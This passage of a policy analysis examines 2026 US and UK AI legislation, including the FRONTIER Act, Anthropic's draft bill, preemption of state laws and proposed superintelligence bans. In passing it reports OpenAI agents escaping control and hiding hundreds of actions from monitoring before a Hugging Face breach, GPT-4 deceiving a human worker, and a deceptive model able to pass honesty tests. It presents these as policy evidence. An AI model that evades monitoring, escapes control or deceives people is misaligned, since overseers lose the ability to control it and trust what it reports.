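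He gives more detail on monitoring, drawing on Daniel Kokotajlo, who criticized Barten in 2020 and later became a governance researcher at OpenAI. Kokotajlo wants a law requiring AI researchers to post information about their training runs in a public database, so that academics, auditors and competitors can warn others if they see something dangerous. This would be a disclosure law like California's, but far more demanding.

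Matthew Butterick's *Big AI to humanity* (2026) is the most detailed reply to Witt. Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies, accepts that air-crash investigators have made flying safer, but points out that a separate agency writes and enforces the aviation rules. He thinks AI investigators would achieve little without a similar agency. He is right about the limits, but investigators can still find causes that a later regulator would need to know. He also objects to a global ban, arguing that no country would make itself poorer while its rivals grew, and that a halt to research would leave people free to misuse existing open models. The second objection is sound, but it concerns today's models, and the ban is mainly meant to prevent more powerful ones.

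Hardly any of these writers say which developers a law should cover. They complain about a few rich companies, which suggests a narrow law, but their proposals to stop or pause AGI research would have to cover everyone. Kokotajlo's database would apply to all AI researchers, including academics whose models pose no danger.

### Congress goes home

The House of Representatives gave the press an example of government inaction a week after Coxon resigned. On 16 September it left for a seven-week break before the midterm elections, although Democrats had demanded that it stay and pass AI legislation. Jennifer Shutt reports in *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability* that Speaker Mike Johnson defended the decision with a version of the argument that it is too early to legislate. He said "nobody in the room knows yet" what an AI law should look like, because legislators did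 not have the latest information from the laboratories. He wanted company executives to regulate themselves.

If legislators lack information that companies have, they have a good reason to require the companies to share it. Johnson's complaint therefore supports a disclosure law better than it supports delay. He also praised a 273-page bipartisan report from December 2024, saying it meant Congress would not be caught unprepared. He then said the technology had moved too far for legislators to turn the report's recommendations into law. Waiting would make that problem worse.

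In *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI, the House went home early* (Summers and McDaniel, 2026), the NPR reporter Eric McDaniel answers the claim that legislators don't understand AI well enough. He says that legislators set goals and create the institutions in which experts work. Nobody expects them to know how to build a nuclear bomb before they regulate one. His answer is good if the experts know what to require. Drug regulators have clinical trials, but Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, which suggests that AI experts have nothing comparable for the most advanced systems. So the comparison works better for rules on securing a test than for prior authorization.

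McDaniel also lists choices that people usually skip when they call to "regulate AI". Congress would have to decide whether the states may go further than federal law, and whether to use an industry body with voluntary standards, a government agency or something in between. In *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026), David Rubenstein argues that the states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. From California, Chabria backed the FRONTIER Act but worried about relying on federal officials to prevent a catastrophe when they could not contain measles.

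### Suspicion of the companies' motives

Some journalists distrusted the alarm. Whitney Curry Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, called the reaction to Coxon "mass panic", which they consider the worst setting for making policy. Writing in The American Prospect, a left-wing magazine, they suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because the companies are spending investors' money so quickly. They also point to signs that the two companies and Google were setting up their own standards organization, and fear that the largest developers will form a cartel. The conservative National Review was also suspicious of market leaders who ask for regulation, according to The Week.

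A company that spends heavily on every new model would save money if its competitors had to slow down too, but a financial motive doesn't make a warning false. It also explains Coxon and Benton's warnings less well than their former employer's, because they gave up their jobs. But a long pause would be expensive for a company with large computing bills, because it needs revenue from new models to pay them. An October opinion article in Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade, about 80% of it in contracts it can't cancel.

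If Wimbish and Dayen are right about the motive, that is mainly a reason not to let companies agree on a slowdown among themselves. Public officials could write and enforce a law that imposes the same limits without a private agreement between competitors, although it might still favour the companies that lobbied for it.

Katherine Mangu-Ward, who edits the libertarian magazine Reason, argued in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI* (2024) that rules would restrict innovation and that the largest companies would help write them for their own benefit. She also said nobody knew where AI was going, and politicians were less likely than technologists to find out. A law that binds only the richest developers partly answers her concern about large companies, since it places the costs on them and spares their smaller competitors. But a small company that grew past the threshold would then face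 rules that its larger rivals had helped write.

Mangu-Ward's point about uncertainty, like the argument that regulation is premature, is a weaker objection to requiring disclosure than to setting detailed technical rules. She was also reassured that prominent people in AI spent so much time asking whether they should build it. By September 2026, some of them were saying publicly that the race kept them from acting on their answer.

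### Whether existing law is enough

Wimbish and Dayen ask in their subtitle, "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, gives the best account of those laws. Just after the White House Accord, she argued that AI executives are wrong to talk as if no laws applied to them. The table applies her list of laws to AI development.

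| Existing law | What it generally punishes | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Selling a defective or dangerous product that injures someone | A model that escapes during testing may not be a product yet |
| Negligence and other torts | Causing harm by failing to take reasonable care | Courts have little experience of what care an AI laboratory should take |
| Consumer protection | Unfair or deceptive business practices | The victims of an escaped model may not be the company's customers |
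| Criminal law | Serious wrongdoing, usually with intent, knowledge or recklessness | Executives may not have known what their agents were doing |

Khan says that several judges have already let such lawsuits against AI companies proceed, and that prosecutors can pursue executives personally. These laws also apply to companies of any size, so they avoid the problem of choosing a threshold. A start-up below every threshold in California, New York and Illinois can still be held liable for negligence.

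Butterick agrees that the United States has enough laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but says it lacks federal officials willing to use them. He concludes that passing more laws would be an empty gesture until that changes. But if officials won't enforce the laws, existing law isn't enough either. A new statute could also reduce dependence on federal prosecutors by letting states or victims sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is also a doubtful example, because it requires intent.

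The more serious weakness is that damages come after the harm. The October article in Common Dreams argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the damage, which isn't true of an existential catastrophe. The same problem arises well short of extinction. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules, so a disaster that killed a million people would cost

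1,000,000 × $13 million = $13 trillion.

The article reports that Anthropic sought to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. Even if a court took the company's entire value, it would cover only about 15% of a $13 trillion loss. A company that expected a 1% chance of such a disaster would impose an expected cost of $130 billion on other people, but its investors would expect to lose only $20 billion because limited liability protects them from having to pay the rest.

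Besides awarding damages, a judge can order a company to stop something that is likely to cause serious harm, and California is asking for court-ordered changes at OpenAI. But the state first has to learn about the danger and persuade a judge that it is real. In early July 2026 nobody outside OpenAI knew that its agents were out of control, so no one could have asked for an order in time to protect Hugging Face.

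Khan writes that Congress will have to legislate, and suggests mandatory testing of advanced systems, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies. She wants officials to use existing laws while Congress works on new ones. This is a stronger position than the one in Wimbish and Dayen's subtitle.

The Common Dreams article proposes that Congress block frontier developers from selling shares to the public until they have a federal licence. The licence would require independent evaluation before deployment and insurance in proportion to the possible harm, and it would let public authorities pause training regardless of any computing contract. Companies that are already publicly traded, such as Google's parent company, would also need a licence for their frontier work. Tying the licence to share sales would give Congress leverage when a company needs approval anyway. However,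 a well-funded laboratory like Safe Superintelligence could avoid the rule by staying private, unless Congress also required licences from private companies.

### What the polls show

Chabria writes that the public is "increasingly skeptical" of letting the AI industry govern itself, but she cites no poll. Two surveys from 2025 support her claim that people want rules, but they predate the breach, so they can't show whether opinion has changed since.

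In April and May 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. About 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules.

That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, surveyed 2,000 American adults about more specific policies. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for restrictions, so its choice of questions deserves more caution than Gallup's.

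Gallup's 80% is almost no evidence of support for a ban. Someone who wants companies to publish their test results and someone who wants to close the laboratories could both choose "rules" over speed. The institute's question is closer to a ban, but its 64% includes both people who would never allow superhuman AI and people who would allow it once it was proven safe. Nobody can prove that yet, so both groups should oppose building it today, but they would disagree about whether a law should expire. People could answer either question without having to accept that China might get ahead, which was the main drawback that Trump and Johnson raised against acting in September 2026.

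## The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Obernolte is a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, and Trahan is a Massachusetts Democrat. Their detailed bill on frontier AI was followed in October by the publication of a rival draft by Anthropic. Both would give the federal government a way to stop a dangerous model and would override parts of the state laws.

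### Three sizes of developer

Like the state laws, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts them into tiers by revenue and AI spending over the past three years. Each tier also has all the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
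| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

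Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, supports the tiers because he wants to regulate the "handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and leave start-ups free to work on new technology (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute and money thresholds but never lower them. That is a poor choice if dangerous abilities spread mainly because training needs less compute over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, which is less than DeepSeek used for V3. An official who foresaw this would have to ask Congress for a new law to lower the compute threshold.

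### A large developer and a small one

OpenAI would almost certainly be in the top tier. It would have to publish a framework, as it already does in California, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for what the framework must contain. An auditor would check whether OpenAI followed the framework, and a separate verifier would report at least every six months on whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

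On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's security staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The bill treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt, and the developer has 72 hours to report it after having good reason to believe it has occurred. On that reading, if these rules had been in force, OpenAI's report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

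OpenAI could have disputed this, because the bill does not define loss of control and the staff thought they had fixed the problem. The report would also have gone confidentially to the Commerce Department, so Hugging Face would not have received a warning. But the Under Secretary could have ordered an extra assessment straight away.

A well-funded laboratory with no products, like Safe Superintelligence, would have much lighter duties. If it trained a model above the compute threshold, it would be a frontier developer, but without $50 million in revenue it would not count as a large one, however much it spent. It would have to report incidents, and officials could fine it up to $1 million a day for failing to, whereas the state laws penalize only large developers. But it would not need a framework or an auditor, and it would not have to publish anything unless it released a model.

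The low revenue threshold would at least cover such a company soon after it began selling. If it had already spent $1 billion and started earning $2 billion a year on 1 January 2027, its revenue would pass $50 million in nine days. It would count as large from 1 February 2027, eleven months earlier than under the state laws.

### Verifiers and the prematurity argument

The bill's independent verification organizations are its main answer to the claim that it is too early to legislate. Congress would set the goal of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", but not the tests. Each organization would apply for a licence with its own plan for assessing developers, including how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete.

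Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of regulation and campaigns for it, argues that fixed rules won't work, even perfect ones, and that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science advances. This is a good answer to the prematurity argument's premise that bad rules persist, because a verifier could replace a useless test within a month, while a legislature might take years.

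It is a weaker answer to the premise that nobody has a standard of safety. The bill considers a model's risk acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If B is the value of the benefits, L the loss in a catastrophe and p the probability of that catastrophe, a simple version of the test is

p × L < B, or p < B ÷ L.

Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100 billion but might cause a million deaths, a loss of about $13 trillion at the value US agencies place on a life. The model passes if p is below about 0.8%. A verifier therefore has to know whether the chance is nearer 0.1% or 5%, and nobody has a tested way to find out. The test would also let a very profitable model carry a larger risk, even if the people who might die received few of the benefits.

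The same difficulty arises when the Under Secretary licenses a verifier, who must first show that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. On a strict reading, no applicant could honestly qualify today. That would suspend the whole scheme, because developers have to hire a verifier only within a year after the first suitable one gets its licence. A looser reading would avoid this, but the licence would then certify more than anyone can know.

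Fathom says verifiers would be accountable for "real-world outcomes", but catastrophes are too rare to reveal which verifiers are bad. If a careless verifier approved systems with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of ten years without one would be 0.99^10, or about 90%. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence would be their main worry. Since each developer chooses its own verifier, it has a reason to choose a lenient one. Before 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings were too generous.

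Verifiers could still do useful work now. METR and Redwood found, without a theory of safe AI, that OpenAI's agents could hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. An assessor learns something definite by finding a fault like that, and much less by finding nothing. The bill would more accurately reflect what verifiers can establish if it directed them to look for inadequate precautions and did not treat their approval as evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

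### The power to stop a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe much as the state laws do, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage, but adds help with a cyber weapon. The process would have four steps:

1. A verifier that finds such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may also act without a verifier.
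2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect on delivery and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
3. The developer may demand a hearing within ten days, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order.
4. The Secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it after making a new finding.

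Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would normally also cover modified copies of the model and later models that the developer trained largely on its outputs.

Fathom objects that this power comes too late. It wants officials to be able to make companies close gaps in their precautions before a catastrophe is imminent. If a verifier finds that a very large developer's precautions are inadequate but disaster isn't close, the bill requires the company to say what it has done or plans to do about each recommendation. It doesn't clearly require the company to carry the recommendations out. The Under Secretary could add some of them to the minimum requirements for frameworks, but writing regulations takes months.

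The power may extend beyond imminent harms, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A Secretary could argue that the risk is present today even if the harm is a year away. A court might reject that reading because it would make the word "imminent" pointless. This question may determine whether officials could stop a training run because it was likely to produce a dangerous model.

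The wording is narrow because a power to stop any model with inadequate safeguards would come close to prior authorization, and a Secretary could use it against a company the president disliked. The Hugging Face breach would probably not have justified an order under either reading, since the damage was far below $1 billion.

### Which state laws would survive

The bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI should survive.

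The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill displaces fewer laws but has no expiry date. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, thinks even three years is too long because it is "a lifetime in AI".

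A single set of rules helps companies, and it could also improve safety if the federal rules were stricter. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that preemption in the June draft could remove state law before the evaluation methods and qualified assessors exist to replace it. The July bill also preempts state law immediately, while large developers get at least a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the verifiers may come much later. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

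Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, reached a similar verdict on the June draft in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing.

Trahan has since moved towards the critics' position. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By the end of the month nobody had published the full text. A floor would close the timing gap if courts compared state laws with the federal duties already in force. But someone would have to decide, for example, whether a state law with a faster reporting deadline but smaller fines is more protective.

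### Anthropic's path from disclosure to testing

In June 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a national transparency standard and opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. Later that year the company endorsed SB 53. Anthropic argued that without it, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. In December Anthropic said the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning such commitments.

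The law did not do that for Anthropic's promise to pause, which was part of a separate voluntary policy until the company dropped it two months later.

On 10 June 2026 Amodei published an essay saying it was time to "go beyond transparency". According to Quartz (2026), he compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are useful but can kill many people. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic also asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

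The three comparisons support different laws. In the United States, an aircraft maker needs official approval for its design, and a drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Car makers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles, and the government can order a recall. Aviation officials can also trust their tests because engineers understand why wings break. Amodei's call for testing is reasonable even without comparable knowledge of AI, since poor tests still catch some dangers, but such tests can't provide the assurance that aircraft certification does.

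### The October draft

Politico revealed Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. It resembles the car model more than the aircraft model, because a developer could release a system without approval and the government could then try to stop it. The table compares the draft bill with the FRONTIER Act as introduced, based on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

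| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, at once | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Size of the danger | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | The same |
| Source of the danger | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber weapons, cyberattacks, serious unsupervised crimes, loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
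| Outside assessors | Need a licence | Must register |
| Other federal agencies | May not restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe | May not halt a model on their own |
| State rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Displaced | Displaced |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Included |

The most important difference is that Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge before a model is stopped. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model stops first, and a court can usually review only the final order. The delay under Anthropic's draft might be short, since a judge can act within hours in an emergency. But when nobody can measure the risk well, whoever has to prove the case will often lose. Anthropic's draft therefore favours developers in doubtful cases, which are likely to be common.

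Anthropic had reason to want a court involved. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a hostile Secretary could stop a company's work for up to 45 days, during which a court could hear only a constitutional challenge. A compromise would let the Secretary's order take effect immediately but require a judge to confirm it within a few days.

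Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's spokesperson says the draft contains the proposals the company has advocated since June and would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". In June, Anthropic defended the states' powers only "absent a strong federal law", so Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* goes too far in saying that the draft's preemption contradicts the company's June position. The dispute is about whether this law would be strong enough.

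### Do large companies want rules or protection?

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. Axios expected Amodei's June proposals to draw accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The October draft invites the opposite suspicion, that Anthropic wants weak rules to keep the government and the states from intervening.

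There is some evidence for each view. Testing rules cost Anthropic less than a competitor that has to build a safety team from nothing. But the draft bill's judge, short list of dangers, bar on other agencies and preemption all protect developers. The last two are weak evidence of Anthropic writing its own exemption, because members of Congress put them in the FRONTIER Act too. The judge and the shorter list are better evidence of that.

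Anthropic supported a Massachusetts AI safety bill, while OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions and suggested a requirement like one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI has its own interest in federal law. In 2024 it wanted a federal law instead of SB 1047, and on 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported.

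A large company can want a law to both regulate and protect it. The company accepts duties it can mostly meet already, and in return it gets one regulator and fewer surprises. The public may still benefit if the duties are real. Congress can test whether a company is sincere by offering the duties without the protection, for example through federal minimum standards that leave stricter state laws in place.

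The companies' influence is a concern even when their proposals are sound. In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a separate safety bill. Thune is the majority leader, and *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said the bill was the only viable option before 2027. Newsquawk (2026) later relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on the bill on hold. Few members of the public could have delayed it, though the headline does not show whether Anthropic wanted the bill to be stronger or weaker.

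### The administration's alternative

President Trump prefers voluntary oversight. A few days before Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, he signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary reviews of advanced models. Koonin reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The best argument for the order is that binding rules would be premature, and that argument is strongest against prior authorization.

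That argument does not apply to most of either bill. The FRONTIER Act would require licences for verifiers, not for models. A large developer would have to register before developing or running a frontier model, but officials could not refuse registration on the grounds that they thought the model was unsafe. Amodei wanted Congress to make the order's testing compulsory, which is also different from requiring a permit.

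The administration has been less permissive in practice than the order suggests. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June followed an export-control directive, so the government stopped a developer without a licensing law or the hearings and time limits that the FRONTIER Act would provide. Both bills would prevent the government from stopping a developer this way when the reason is an imminent catastrophe. Developers who fear arbitrary decisions may therefore prefer having a statute to having none.

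The White House has also tried to remove state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the government can ask courts to strike one down.

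### The votes after the 2026 elections

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By early December there was no sign of either. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

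They would do so in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If everyone votes and every Democrat supports a bill, the numbers are as follows.

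| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | At least 259 | 56 |
| Votes needed to pass a bill | 218 | 60 to end debate, then a simple majority |
| Republicans needed to pass it | None | 4 |
| Votes needed to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed to override | Up to 31 | 11 |

It looks possible to find four Republican senators, since Cruz and Thune were already negotiating a bill, but it is much harder to find eleven who would defy Trump, along with about 30 Republicans in the House. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

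Getting Trump's signature is the easier route, and he wants Congress to preempt state laws. A bill that displaced state laws completely might get his support but lose many Democrats. Trahan's floor would have the opposite effect, because companies could still face different rules in each state. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says the real question is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach".

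Butler suggests Congress find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Companies would get a more uniform standard and the public would lose little, but Republicans would have to accept rules at least as strict as those in Democratic states. Those rules may get stricter while Congress negotiates. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, which would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

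## Bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain

In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States proposed banning artificial superintelligence before anyone builds it. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would let the government stop a particular model once someone has reason to think it dangerous. Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) on 23 September.

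Officials enforcing a ban on superintelligence would have to recognize which systems it covers, and this is a problem for both bills. They would not have to decide whether those systems are safe, which is why a ban seems to avoid the argument that regulation is premature.

### The American bill

The ban in the American bill is permanent and applies to every person and organization. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a copy of the sponsors' press release, people who violate the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them.

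The bill would also pause training runs that use more than 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's threshold, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules in place. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The bill would require the government to pursue international agreements against superintelligence.

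The ban would apply even to a student who found a way to build superintelligence on a laptop. The pause would not, because its threshold is a run of 10^25 operations, which would cost about $10 million at $1 per 10^18 operations. That is a modest sum in this industry, so the pause would bind many more companies than the American laws with revenue thresholds do.

Nobody knows how long the pause would last. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and it opened two months later, but mostly by combining existing agencies. A department for AI would have to hire experts and then write regulations, and writing regulations often takes a federal agency more than a year. The president would also choose the department's head, so a president who disliked the law could end the pause early by having the department issue weak rules, and a very cautious one could prolong it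 by having the department issue none.

The approval stage is prior authorization. Without a workable safety theory, the department could either refuse every application, which would effectively continue the pause, or approve models based on tests that prove little.

### Do present models already count?

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September the press release described a system that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Under both versions, a system also counts as superintelligent if it is capable of disempowering humanity.

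Under the early wording, the ban might have covered models already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the plan, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Brockman has a commercial interest in that claim, so his opinion isn't strong evidence. But any system that did qualify would have met the test, because an AGI at least matches people at most intellectual work. The phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks" is also easy to satisfy. In 2023 GPT-4 did better than most human candidates in many academic and professional exams, and a prosecutor could have called that a broad range.

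The later wording is better because a model that merely equals people no longer counts as superintelligent. But it still leaves open which people to compare the model with. Suppose a court considers ten domains, and a model outperforms typical adults in nine, average professionals in six and the best experts in two. The model is superintelligent compared with typical adults or average professionals, but not compared with the best experts. The result also depends on the kind of test, since a model that answers exam questions very well may still fail at a month-long project.

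A court would probably choose the strictest comparison, because the bill's sponsors say they don't want to ban ordinary AI. But a developer facing 20 years in prison should not have to rely on a court doing so. American courts can strike down a criminal law if it is so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

Other proposals use different definitions. The definition in a 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley, summarized by CongressDocket, combines superhuman cognitive performance with long-term autonomous operation. Sobel's bill defines systems by what they could do to the state, regardless of their intelligence. Its definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, covers a system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities (the government, armed forces,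 intelligence services and police).

The British definition fits the danger more closely and clearly excludes a model that is merely good at exams. But "circumvent" is broad, so a model that helped criminals hide from the police on a large scale might meet the definition without being superintelligent in any usual sense. The definition also makes danger part of what superintelligence means, so a brilliant system that reliably obeyed the authorities might be legal in Britain but illegal in the United States.

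President Trump has made the word "superintelligence" even less precise. He told the United Nations in September that American government documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because, he said, "artificial" makes it sound fake. Courts would apply a statute's own definition, but Congress would be banning "superintelligence" while the president's documents praised it.

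### Learning too late that the law was broken

Suppose a company starts training a model in January and expects it to fall short of the legal definition of superintelligence. In June, tests show that the model outperforms experts in most fields. If the ban applies regardless of intent, the company is punished for an accident. If it applies only to people who meant to build superintelligence, a company that meant to build something slightly weaker has committed no crime. In both cases, the system already exists by the time anyone learns that it meets the definition, and a system able to overpower a government might not let officials delete it.

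With prison at stake, developers would also have even more reason not to look for dangerous abilities.

Criminal law often deals with uncertain outcomes by punishing recklessness. A driver who unintentionally kills someone may go to prison for taking an obvious risk. This works because people know what dangerous driving looks like, but nobody can say with similar confidence which training runs have a substantial chance of producing superintelligence. Speed limits avoid this problem by restricting something drivers can measure, and the equivalent for AI is to restrict measurable precursors of superintelligence.

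The American bill does this with its compute pause, and it also bans systems with what Casar calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists three of these: the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions. The deception criterion is much too broad if courts read it literally, because any capable chatbot can deceive people if asked. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment and so persuaded a human worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots.

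The sponsors may intend something milder. The press release says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI. But a developer can't reliably remove the ability to deceive. It can only train the model to behave honestly and test whether it does, and a model that deceives well might pass the tests.

### Precursors in the British bill

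The campaign group ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* sorts precursors into resources, skills and "accelerants", and treats each differently.

| Precursor | What it includes | What the draft does |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute, and anything else the Home Secretary adds | Large suppliers record who uses it, how much and why; every supplier reports suspected crimes |
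| Skills | Breaking into computers, harmful manipulation, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology, all without meaningful human control | Developers take prescribed precautions to avoid material improvements |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research | A ban, with up to life in prison |

The draft contains no compute limit, so its ban applies to everyone, regardless of their resources. But most of the record-keeping falls on companies that supply a large share of the country's AI computing.

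To deal with accidents, the draft makes it a crime to develop superintelligence recklessly as well as intentionally. A court would presume that a substantial risk existed if a developer's work had materially improved one of the precursor skills. The developer would still be innocent if it had given the risk due consideration and acted reasonably. Ignoring test results or warnings would count against it, which partly removes the incentive to avoid looking for risks.

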